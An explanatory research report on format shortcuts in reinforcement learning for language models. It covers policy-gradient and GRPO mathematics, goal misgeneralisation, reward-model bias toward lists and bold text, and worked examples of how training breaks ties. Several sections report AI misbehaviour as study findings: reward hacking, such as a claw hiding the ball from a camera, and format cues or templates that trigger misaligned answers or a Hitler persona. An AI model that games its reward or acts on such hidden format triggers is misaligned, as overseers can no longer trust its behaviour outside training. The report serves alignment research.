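# Format shortcuts in reinforcement learning for language models: how they are learned, why simple ones win, and how they generalise

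## Reinforcement learning for language models and what a training format is

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its actions numerical scores, called rewards, and making actions with higher rewards more likely. A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a token, and writes by drawing one token after another. Developers apply reinforcement learning in the last stages of making the model, after it has learned to continue text from a huge collection of documents and, in most cases, to answer questions by imitating worked examples. They score whole answers, and training makes answers that score well more likely.

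Developers score the model's answers only on the prompts they chose, and both prompts and answers come in particular layouts, such as a chat template, a set of tags, or a fixed place for the final answer. A model can earn full reward by following some feature of the layout instead of the rule the developers intended. This habit is a format shortcut, and it looks the same as following the intended rule until the layout changes.

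### One step of training

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how the language-model version differs from the reinforcement learning that researchers developed for games and robots. In a game, each action changes the situation in which the next one takes place. In the standard language-model setting, one prompt and one complete response make up a whole episode, and the response has no influence on which prompt comes next. (Models that use tools over many turns need the longer version.)

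A training step begins with a prompt x from the training set. The model samples one or more responses y, and a scorer gives each a reward R(x, y). The scorer may be a second neural network that has learned to predict human preferences, or, for mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer. The model's rule for choosing responses is its policy, written π(y | x): the probability of response y given prompt x. Training aims to maximise the expected reward,

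J(π) = E[R(x, y)],

where E stands for the average over prompts from the training set and over responses that the policy itself produces. A prompt in a layout that the training set lacks has no term in this average. Two policies with the same J are tied, however differently they behave on other prompts, and there are usually a great many of them.

Computing J exactly is infeasible because it would require summing over every possible response. Developers instead estimate its gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to increase J fastest. The parameters affect J only through the probabilities π(y | x), and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of J is therefore an average over sampled responses, where each response contributes the change that would make it more likely, scaled by its reward.

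Such an estimate is noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, typically the average reward for that prompt, reduces the noise and leaves the expected gradient as it was, because equal pushes on all responses cancel out when the probabilities must sum to one. The remainder, reward minus average, is the advantage A, and the policy gradient takes the form

∇J(π) = E[A(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)].

Responses above the average become more likely and responses below it less likely.

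Older algorithms train an additional network to supply the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026) points out that how informative the result is depends on the group's size and how much its rewards vary. For example, if a model answers a question eight times, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, and two answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25. The correct answers then have an advantage of 0.75 before the division and about 1.7 after it, while the wrong ones have −0.25 and about −0.6. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update, even if four answers came from sound reasoning and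 four from a trick.

When each response gets a single score, GRPO also gives every token in the response the same advantage, so the opening phrase, the tags and the decisive step of the calculation receive equal credit for a correct answer.

Many training runs add a restraint. A KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference model π₀, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

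E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over responses that the current policy produces. It is large when the policy often gives responses that the reference model would rarely give. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, and the policy that exactly optimises the penalised objective still depends on the reference model's probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04, with 64 responses per question. Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common since developers turned to training on checkable answers, and that many reasoning runs don't use them. In its usual form the penalty, like the reward, applies only to training prompts, so it affects behaviour on other layouts only indirectly, through the parameters that all prompts share.

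### Formats, cues and shortcuts

A training format is the surface form in which tasks are posed or answered during training. The most general example on the prompt side is the chat template, a short program that turns a list of messages into the single stream of tokens that the model reads. In Lambert's example, the list contains a system message (an instruction that the user normally does not see) and a user's question. The template puts a marker before each message to name its role, another after it, and a final marker to open the assistant's turn. Other model families use different markers. Prompt formats also include fixed headers and the layout of tool descriptions and tool results.

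In the response, developers often ask the model to put its final answer in a box or between tags, so that a checking program can find it, or to show its reasoning before answering. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) used an especially simple response format for multiple-choice questions. The model wrote "I am Alice, the answer is" (or "I am Bob"), followed by a letter in square brackets, or by a zero for a refusal. In a variant of the experiment, the language of the visible reasoning, English or Chinese, replaced the name.

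Training on a single format is common and often harmless. *DeepSeekMath* confined reinforcement learning to about 144,000 mathematics questions in a format where the model writes out its reasoning in steps. The trained model improved on every benchmark evaluated, including those where it used tools to solve problems. Harm requires a format cue, which is a detectable feature of the format that correlates with which behaviour earns reward. Suppose the intended rule is to be cautious when a request is dangerous. A header would be a format cue if training rewarded caution on every prompt with that header and a direct answer on every prompt without it.

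The idea of a shortcut comes from research on image recognition and other supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of that work, defines shortcuts in terms of a task and the features relevant to solving it in the intended way. A correlation between any other feature and the correct output is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. In the survey's running example, a model must distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a model can do well on the training pictures by looking at the background, and then fail on a landbird beside a lake. If the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. A feature can be spurious even if it predicts the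 label perfectly throughout the training data.

In reinforcement learning, a format shortcut is a policy that earns reward in training by following a format cue instead of the intended rule. An image classifier receives pictures and labels, with no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. Similarly, a language model in reinforcement learning typically receives one number per response.

### The coin at the end of the level

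Even a correct reward may not determine which rule an agent learns. In the classic demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level" earned the same reward.

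Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They missed it less often than an agent that could not detect coins would have, so the coin still had some influence on their behaviour.

"Reach the end" could mean heading for the wall or moving right. To separate these rules, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic, the separate network that supplied the baseline in this training, assigned the highest value to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The agent and the critic thus learned different substitutes for the coin from the same reward signal in a single training run.

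In a maze experiment from the same paper, where position was not a factor, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from another source, such as the network or the learning algorithm.

These are small networks playing simple games, and the researchers deliberately arranged the coincidence between coin and wall. The result shows that when several rules agree on every training example, reward alone does not determine which one a network learns. The experiments do not measure how often such coincidences arise when developers train language models.

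### Three failures that look alike

A model that scored well in training can do badly later for different reasons. One is that it acts incompetently outside its training distribution, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls capability misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, for example, an agent might be killed by an enemy or get stuck halfway through the level.

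The reward may also have been wrong from the start. A reward function is misspecified to the extent that its scores don't match the designers' preferences, and gaining high reward from the mismatch is reward hacking. Ngo and colleagues cite a policy trained to grab a ball with a claw while human supervisors judged its success through a camera. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and the supervisors rewarded it. Language models have similarly produced text that scores very highly under a learned reward function but badly with human raters.

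CoinRun fits neither description, because the agent kept its skill and the reward was correct: the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded only that. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from a faulty reward by applying the training reward in the new situation. A policy that exploits a faulty reward still scores well while doing something its designers dislike, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly. Format shortcuts belong in the same category as the CoinRun failure, which arose because several rules satisfied a correct reward on everything in the training set.

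Barzdukas and colleagues produced a failure of this kind in a language model. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of the same multiple-choice science questions. They taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, by imitation to respond under one of two names. As Alice, it answers correctly after the A header and refuses after the B header, and as Bob it does the reverse. The model used each name about half the time. They then ran reinforcement learning on prompts with the A header alone, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of name. The model came to answer as Alice almost always. Its accuracy after the A header rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while its accuracy after the B header fell from 40% to zero.

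The questions were identical, so the model had not lost the knowledge it needed. The reward for correct answers was also sound. A third policy, answering correctly after both headers, would have earned as much reward in training as Alice did, but the imitation data contained no examples of it and training did not produce it. Three other models, of up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Barzdukas and colleagues built in the two habits beforehand and offer the result as an existence proof, so it does not show how often ordinary training leads to such splits.

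Langosco et al. and Ngo et al. call such cases goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the policy competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. For language models, "rule" is a safer word than "goal", because a habit of refusing after a certain header need not involve a goal.

The distinction affects the choice of remedy. If the scorer is already correct, changing it won't help. More ability may not help either, and Ngo and colleagues argue that it can make matters worse, because a policy that plans better towards the wrong goal gets further from the intended one. The direct remedy is to include training examples on which the competing rules earn different rewards. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. The remedy worked less well in a maze experiment where the target was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner.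 When Langosco and colleagues varied its position within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

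## How a training format comes to predict what is rewarded

Developers reward a language model on a limited set of formats, but people use it in many others, so something other than reward must determine much of its behaviour in those formats.

### Counting tied policies

Suppose a model can meet a task in six formats, and within each format it either always does the task or always refuses. There are then 2⁶ = 64 possible policies. Developers train the model on three of the formats, with a reward of 1 for doing the task and 0 for refusing. A policy earns full reward if it does the task in all three, whatever it does in the other three, so 2³ = 8 policies tie for the highest reward. One of them does the task in every format, one does it only in the trained formats, and six also do it in one or two of the untrained formats. With m possible behaviours and k untrained formats, the number of tied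 policies is mᵏ.

Real policies are probabilistic and might refuse 30% of the time in some format. The tied policies then include every combination of three refusal probabilities between 0 and 1, and the eight above are the cases where each probability is either 0 or 1. Collecting more rewards on the same three formats doesn't shrink this set.

The count treats the choices as independent, but in a neural network the same parameters produce the behaviour in every format, so training on three formats usually changes behaviour in the other three as well. These shared parameters, rather than the reward, make some of the eight policies much more likely outcomes than others.

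In this example every trained format rewarded the same behaviour, so none of them served as a cue. Suppose instead that the developers want a model to refuse dangerous requests and carry out harmless ones. All their dangerous examples are chat messages, and all their harmless examples are tasks with tools. Training then covers two of the four combinations of request and layout, and 2² = 4 policies tie:

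| Policy | Harmless, tools (trained) | Dangerous, chat (trained) | Dangerous, tools | Harmless, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the danger (intended) | does it | refuses | refuses | does it |
| Follows the layout | does it | refuses | does it | refuses |
| Refuses only dangerous chat | does it | refuses | does it | does it |
| Does only harmless tool tasks | does it | refuses | refuses | refuses |

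Developers could build this dataset without noticing, for example if one team writes safety prompts as short chat questions while another builds the tool tasks. Safety prompts that all read like exam questions would have a similar effect, with their test-like style as the cue.

With examples of the missing combinations in training, the intended policy earns more reward than the policy that follows the layout, but the difference is small if there are only a few. If these examples make up a fraction ε of the training prompts, the intended policy earns an average reward of 1 and the policy that follows the layout earns 1 − ε, which is 98% of the available reward when ε = 0.02.

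### One template per kind of task

Developers assemble the data for the last stages of training from many datasets, each with its own purpose and its own typical wording and layout. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced odd behaviour in a finished model to these patterns. They studied Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published all the training data, and concentrated on its supervised stage, in which the model imitates worked examples. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. The finished model sometimes answered formally worded questions with code nobody had asked for.

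One of the mathematics datasets linked LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting formulas, to SymPy, a Python library for algebra. LaTeX appeared in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets, and 65% of its responses used SymPy. Tülu 3 has no access to Python, so it can only invent SymPy's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX markup to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their content, the model's use of SymPy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented results were often wrong.

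Another template, with headings such as "Context:", came from data-extraction tasks that called for answers like "YES" or "No". Putting 1,500 logic questions into that template made Tülu 3's answers 70% shorter on average and reduced its accuracy by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model from a different family, hardly changed, which suggests that the changes came from Tülu's training data rather than any difficulty in the template itself.

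Murray and colleagues tested the causal link directly by retraining the model on altered data. About 250 of the original examples asked when someone had invented something they did not invent, and the correct response pointed out the mistake. The model had learned to reject true claims in the same form. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing such training examples reduced the false denials, as did adding questions about true inventions. The retrained models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

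A cue can be much narrower than a template. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never when the question began "Is it true that". Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern of syntax or formatting across their rewordings and did not trace the wrong answer to particular data.

Grammar can also serve as a cue. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* by deliberately correlating grammar with type of fact. They used supervised training to teach OLMo 2 models facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a city belongs to, and gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The neutral wording indicated only that two things were associated, so the meaning of a sentence gave no hint of the type of fact.

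The 7-billion-parameter model completed 92% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern, but only 51% in a pattern that belonged to another type. The 1-billion and 13-billion models fell further, to 42% and 40%. The change of pattern should not have mattered if the models had only memorised which names go together. Reversing the meaning of key words made almost no difference, and the largest model scored 93% with synonyms and 93% with antonyms. Random words in the same grammatical order lowered accuracy to between 13% and 24%, so the pattern was not enough by itself.

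Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in FlanV2, a widely used collection that fits existing tasks into a stock of fixed templates. OLMo-2-7B had trained on this collection. On short texts reworded with synonyms, it judged sentiment with 85% accuracy in familiar templates and 48% in others. This evidence is weaker because the researchers counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it, so ordinary sensitivity to wording could account for part of the gap. They call similar results for GPT-4o speculative because they could not confirm that it had trained on the same collection. They also found that adding templates from tasks without refusals could lead a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

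### Prompts that never change

A fixed system prompt works differently from a template that marks one kind of task. If every training example includes the prompt, its presence predicts nothing within the training data. It does distinguish this training from what the model learned earlier under other prompts. A policy that adopts the new behaviour only when the prompt is present, and otherwise behaves as before, earns the same reward during training as one that adopts the new behaviour everywhere.

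*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a research post on supervised fine-tuning, gives evidence that models often learn something close to the conditional policy. In the post, a behaviour is conditionalised to a pattern if, after training, it is substantially stronger with that pattern than with varied prompts that lack it. The pattern can be any fixed feature of the data, such as a system prompt or a repeated phrase.

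In one of the seven setups, the researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 examples to show pairs of traits, such as answering in French and being playful. Some training runs put an irrelevant sentence in front of every request. Before training, such sentences did not bring out the traits. After training, the traits were partly or wholly missing when the researchers replaced the sentence with a neutral instruction, and wholly missing when they left it out. The suppression was greater with more training data.

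Replacing one bland prompt with another could also change behaviour. When tested under "You are a helpful assistant", a model trained on insecure code under Qwen's standard system prompt showed less general misbehaviour than a model trained under the test prompt itself. Even varied system prompts share the markers that separate them from the rest of the conversation, and the post reports that behaviour can come to depend on those markers.

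The results were mixed. In a setup that taught a model to answer in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the traits carry over better to new kinds of questions. A coding setup was inconclusive. Each data point came from a single random seed, and the models were fairly weak, so the post is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is. Varying the wording helped in several setups. Some runs used inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that asks for an unwanted trait. Using thousands of rewordings of that instruction often restored the wanted behaviour elsewhere, but usually brought back some of the unwanted behaviour too.

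Research on emergent misalignment has found larger effects. In emergent misalignment, a model learns a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, and then behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues, who discovered it, noticed that such models misbehaved more when a question came in a coding context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful chat and trained GPT-4o on the mixture, again with supervised fine-tuning. They then asked the model general questions, such as how to make money quickly.

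With no system prompt, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. When the researchers added a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3% for a model trained on data with 20% insecure code, and to 25.0% at 90%. The newer GPT-4.1 reached 31.2% and 43.3% on the same mixtures. The template mentions code, so it carries some meaning as well as a layout. But GPT-4o without the extra training gave no misaligned answers in this format, so the format alone did not produce them.

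Training on insecure code alone makes these models misbehave under ordinary prompts too. Adding chat examples suppressed that behaviour on prompts that looked like chat, but much of it remained on prompts that looked like code. Training on 10,000 chat examples after the insecure code worked better than training on the two together. It reduced the rate of misbehaviour with the Python template to 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate without the template.

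In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, which Dubiński and colleagues used as a starting point, the cue was more purely a matter of format. The training data contained 90 questions whose answers matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, each with an instruction to put the answer between a start marker and an end marker. Another 3,000 ordinary examples lacked the instruction. Although the 90 questions made up less than 3% of the data, GPT-4.1 learned to associate the persona with the answer format. It behaved normally without the markers, but with them it gave Hitler's name 31% of the time when asked its own.

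### Graders that favour certain layouts

In the cases so far, the layout predicted reward only because it accompanied something else. A grader can also reward the layout itself. In the simplest case, a program looks for the final answer between certain tags and gives no credit to a correct answer elsewhere. Reward models, the networks that predict which answer people would prefer, can favour certain layouts in subtler ways.

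In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) first examined existing preference data. When GPT-4 was the judge, 42.8% of the preferred answers contained bold text, against 16.8% of the others. With human judges, the figures were 7.6% and 4.5%. Better answers might contain more bold text, so the researchers also built 200 pairs of answers for each feature, differing only in that feature. A grader indifferent to bold text would choose the bold version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose it in 89.5% of pairs and chose lists in about 76%. One open reward model preferred bold text in 95.5% of pairs but emojis in only 15%, so the direction of the bias depends on the grader.

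A reward model usually learns such preferences from pairs of answers in which somebody has marked one as better. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer a beats answer b on prompt x is

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where r is the score that the network gives and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts r so that the marked answers become probable winners. This is supervised learning, and the reward model can take a shortcut in it like any other network. If two answers differ only in bold text, the network can raise the probability of the marked answer only by giving bold text a higher score.

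A reward model can learn to prefer a format from very few pairs in which the formatted answer wins. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing the format features they were studying from a preference dataset, then trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on the rest. It preferred lists in 51% of test pairs. Adding pairs in which the answer with a list always won raised this to 77.5% when the added pairs equalled 0.7% of the dataset, and to 71.5% when they equalled 0.14%. The unfiltered dataset had 71,600 pairs, so the smaller addition was at most about 100 pairs. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. The filtering had removed every example in which a plain answer beat one with a list. In a dataset with many such counterexamples, a small addition might have less effect, but the experiment did not test this.

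The researchers then used the biased reward models to train language models. They compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, with two methods that keep collecting new answers from the model as it changes. These were a repeated version of DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. All three increased the use of bold text and lists, and the two that kept collecting new answers increased it most. One round of repeated DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO did with 60,000. Zhang and colleagues explain that adding a list is an easier way to gain reward than writing a better answer.

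In this case the policies no longer earn equal reward, because an answer with a list scores higher than an equally good answer without one. Training therefore favours lists even if the model has no prior inclination towards them. For the language model this is reward hacking, because its designers did not intend to reward lists. The reward model's mistake is an ordinary format shortcut, learned from preference labels that correlated with layout.

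Deleting the offending data removed 57% of the pairs and made the resulting reward model worse at judging quality. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that scored quality and layout separately, and with a penalty for any correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or lists. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 54.5%, with little loss of accuracy on other comparisons.

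### From supervised habits to reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence that models tie behaviour to surface form comes from supervised training, but the resulting habits matter for reinforcement learning because it usually starts from a model that already has them. Murray and colleagues followed several of these habits in Tülu 3 through DPO and then through reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Some grew stronger and others weaker, and the researchers could not predict which, but the habits generally persisted. The invented SymPy output remained even after reinforcement learning on mathematics. These observations come from one family of models, and the retraining experiments that established a cause did not include reinforcement learning.

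Reinforcement learning updates a model on its own responses, while supervised examples often come from elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues isolated this difference within supervised training by teaching GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under a fixed system prompt that described this behaviour. When another model had written the examples, GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions under that prompt 21.6% of the time, compared with 11.6% when it had written them itself. Training on its own examples also eliminated misaligned answers under two similarly worded prompts. A comparable change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably but not Qwen3-32B, so training a model on its own responses seems to weaken the link between the prompt and misaligned behaviour in some models but does not reliably prevent it.

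Direct evidence from reinforcement learning goes back to *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used PPO to train language models as agents in two text-based worlds, one about navigating a grid and the other about household tasks. At each step, the prompt listed the goal, the possible actions, the agent's observations and the items it carried. The researchers wrote this information in four layouts: sections on separate lines, the same sections in another order, sections between tags, and ordinary prose. All four contained the same information, so an ideal agent could do equally well with any of them.

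Prompt overfitting here means that a policy trained on one layout earns significantly more reward on it than on some other layout in the set. Training on the first layout alone raised the success rate of two small Flan-T5 models in the household tasks from at most 45% to more than 90%. Success dropped markedly when the layout changed, so these agents, unlike the CoinRun agent, lost much of their skill in the unfamiliar setting. The models tested had between 78 million and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about recent systems.

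The models' internal representations also depended strongly on the layout. Aissi and colleagues compared how similar these representations were for the same situation in different layouts and for different situations in the same layout. To counter the bias, they added a training term that made representations of the same situation more similar across layouts, relative to those of other situations. Success in the other layouts improved significantly, even though the models were rewarded only in the first. The models had still seen the other layouts during training, because the added term used prompts in those layouts.

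## How training chooses between equally rewarded policies

When policies earn equal reward, which one training favours depends on the starting probabilities, the update rule and chance. A toy model with a few fixed options shows how these factors affect the outcome, and it is simple enough to solve almost completely.

### Why the likelier option grows faster

Suppose a policy chooses among several options, where option i has probability pᵢ and earns reward rᵢ. An option can be a single answer or a complete policy, such as "refuse whenever the layout is a chat". Each option has an adjustable number called a logit, zᵢ, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

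pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Raising zᵢ by a small amount δ adds pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)δ to the probability of option i and takes pᵢpⱼδ from every other option j. The expected reward therefore changes by pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)δ, where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. Gradient ascent changes each logit in proportion to this slope, so in the limit of very small steps

dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

The term in brackets is the advantage of option i. The factor pᵢ appears because the model learns from its own samples, so an option it samples twice as often contributes twice as many updates.

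The logarithm of p₁/p₂ is z₁ − z₂. If options 1 and 2 earn the same reward, they also have the same advantage, and

d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂)(r₁ − r̄).

As long as a worse option still has some probability, the best options have a positive advantage. If two options are tied for best, the more likely one then increases its lead in probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives a more general form of this equation, in which the rewards can differ.

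Barzdukas and colleagues proved a version for complete policies. In their model, the options are fixed policies, training changes only the weight on each, and rᵢ is policy i's average reward over the training prompts. Assuming continuous gradient ascent and rewards that are not all equal, they proved that the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward tends to zero (Proposition 2.1). If two policies share the highest reward and one starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's strictly increases throughout training.

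The proof of the second part uses the quantity exp(−zᵢ), which shrinks as an option's logit grows. Its rate of change is

d/dt exp(−zᵢ) = −(rᵢ − r̄)/Z, where Z = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The right-hand side depends on option i only through its reward, so it is the same for two options with equal reward, and the difference c = exp(−z₂) − exp(−z₁) stays constant. The ratio p₁/p₂ equals exp(−z₂)/exp(−z₁), or 1 + c/exp(−z₁). If option 1 starts with the higher probability, c is positive. The ratio then keeps rising because exp(−z₁) keeps falling.

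### A worked example

The following example was calculated for this report. Options 1 and 2 each earn a reward of 1, and option 3 earns 0. Their starting probabilities are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90, so option 1 starts out 1.5 times as likely as option 2.

The average reward is 0.10 at first, so the three logits change at rates of 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054, 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036 and 0.90 × (−0.1) = −0.090. These rates always sum to zero because the average advantage under the policy's own probabilities is zero. The sum of the logits is therefore a second conserved quantity.

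Setting each starting logit to the logarithm of its probability makes exp(−z₁) = 1/0.06 ≈ 16.67 and exp(−z₂) = 1/0.04 = 25, with a constant difference of about 8.33. The product of all three exp(−zᵢ) stays at 1/(0.06 × 0.04 × 0.90) ≈ 463. When training has brought exp(−z₁) down to 1, exp(−z₂) must be 9.33 and exp(−z₃) must be 463/9.33 ≈ 49.6. The probabilities are proportional to the reciprocals of these numbers, 1, 0.107 and 0.020. Dividing by their total, 1.127, gives 0.887, 0.095 and 0.018. Other points on the path follow in the same way:

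| Point in training | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 1 ÷ option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.900 | 1.5 |
| 50% of responses rewarded | 0.346 | 0.154 | 0.500 | 2.2 |
| 98.2% rewarded | 0.887 | 0.095 | 0.018 | 9.3 |
| 99.9% rewarded | 0.972 | 0.027 | 0.001 | 36 |

Option 2 earns full reward every time the model samples it, and its logit rises throughout training. But its probability peaks at about 0.185 and then falls, because option 1's logit rises faster and the probabilities must sum to one.

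The ratio grows more when the policy has more left to learn. With starting probabilities of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10, option 1 is again 1.5 times as likely as option 2, but the ratio has reached only about 2.1 by the time 98.2% of responses earn the reward. Small initial differences therefore matter most when the rewarded behaviour is rare at the start.

Barzdukas and colleagues left open whether the leading option eventually takes all the probability. In this model it does, which follows from the constant sum of the logits, though their proof does not include this argument. The logits of the worse options fall without limit, so the logit of at least one of the best options must rise without limit. Only the leader's can, because exp(−z) for each of the other best options exceeds the leader's by a fixed amount, which caps their logits. The ratio of the leader's probability to each of theirs therefore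 grows without bound, though real training stops long before the leader has all the probability.

### How general the effect is

Sinha and colleagues conclude that expected-reward training makes such collapse inevitable under any optimisation algorithm. Barzdukas and colleagues show that the natural gradient is an exception. It corrects each step for how strongly the logits affect the probabilities, which cancels the factor pᵢ. The logits then change at the rate rᵢ, up to a constant that all options share. Tied options therefore keep exactly their starting ratio, although worse options still disappear. The amplification comes from ordinary gradient steps on softmax logits rather than from the reward.

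Sinha and colleagues also tested the role of the factor pᵢ by dividing each reward by the estimated probability of its outcome, which removes the factor and gives rare outcomes more credit. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on a single region, even with a bonus for randomness. Dividing the rewards made the policy cover all the regions and reduced its distance from the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the distance fell less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

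### What a KL penalty preserves

A KL penalty changes where training should end up. At the maximum of the penalised objective for one prompt, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total, so R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must have the same value for every response. Solving for π gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β),

a standard result, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves in a few lines. The reference probabilities survive, multiplied by a factor that depends only on reward. Tied responses get the same factor, so they keep their original ratio for any positive β.

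In the worked example, a penalty with β ≈ 0.16 gives the same 98.2% success rate as the third row of the table. The three options then have probabilities of 0.589, 0.393 and 0.018, and the ratio between the first two is still 1.5. Without a penalty, the first two have probabilities of 0.887 and 0.095.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that, at the same optimum, a correct response gains probability in proportion to its starting probability, and offers this as a cause of lost diversity. In the example, option 1 gains 0.529 and option 2 gains 0.353, which widens the gap between their probabilities but keeps the ratio at 1.5.

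The formula describes only the policy that training converges to. At the first step, the policy equals the reference model, so the penalty's gradient is zero and the ratio starts to rise just as it would without a penalty. The penalty pulls the ratio back only later, and a run that stops early may end before this happens.

A neural network may also be unable to represent the ideal mixture, so that no available policy both preserves the original ratio and always earns the reward. Training must then trade closeness to the reference model against success. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a small β is risky in this case, because as β shrinks, even a slight advantage in success eventually outweighs any difference in closeness. A model that makes fewer mistakes when it sticks to one kind of response could therefore stop producing the others despite the penalty.

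A penalty strong enough to preserve the starting model's mixture of solutions can prevent the model from learning a task. Using the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared penalties from β = 0.001 to 0.3 with replay, a method that keeps correct solutions and trains on them again. In the PantryPlan domain, the strongest penalty gave a diversity score of 0.931, close to the starting model's 0.91, and the model solved 82.5% of problems in at least one of eight attempts. Replay scored 0.557 and 79.7%. In a mathematical domain, the same penalty preserved somewhat more diversity than replay, but the success rate was 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for replay.

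### How chance breaks a tie

If two tied options start with exactly equal probabilities, the equations above keep them equal. Actual training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, so the probabilities rarely stay equal. If a batch happens to contain two examples of option 1 and none of option 2, the update makes option 1 more likely than option 2. The next batch will then probably contain more examples of option 1 than of option 2.

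Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, analysed how GRPO without a KL penalty changes the probabilities p₁ and p₂ of two correct responses. With K responses per prompt, the expected change in log(p₁/p₂) at each step is proportional to K(p₁ − p₂) times the advantage that all correct responses share. When p₁ and p₂ are equal, the expected change is zero, but the change in any particular batch usually isn't. They confirmed the effect with a softmax policy that had three correct outputs among a larger set. Even when the outputs started equally likely, GRPO concentrated on one correct output, and which one varied arbitrarily.

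In a 2026 post, the research group Geodesic simulated a policy with three actions, two of which earned the same high reward. Every run started with those two actions equally likely. With small batches and a high learning rate, the runs ended with very different mixtures of the two. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced this variation, because the updates stayed closer to the exact gradient.

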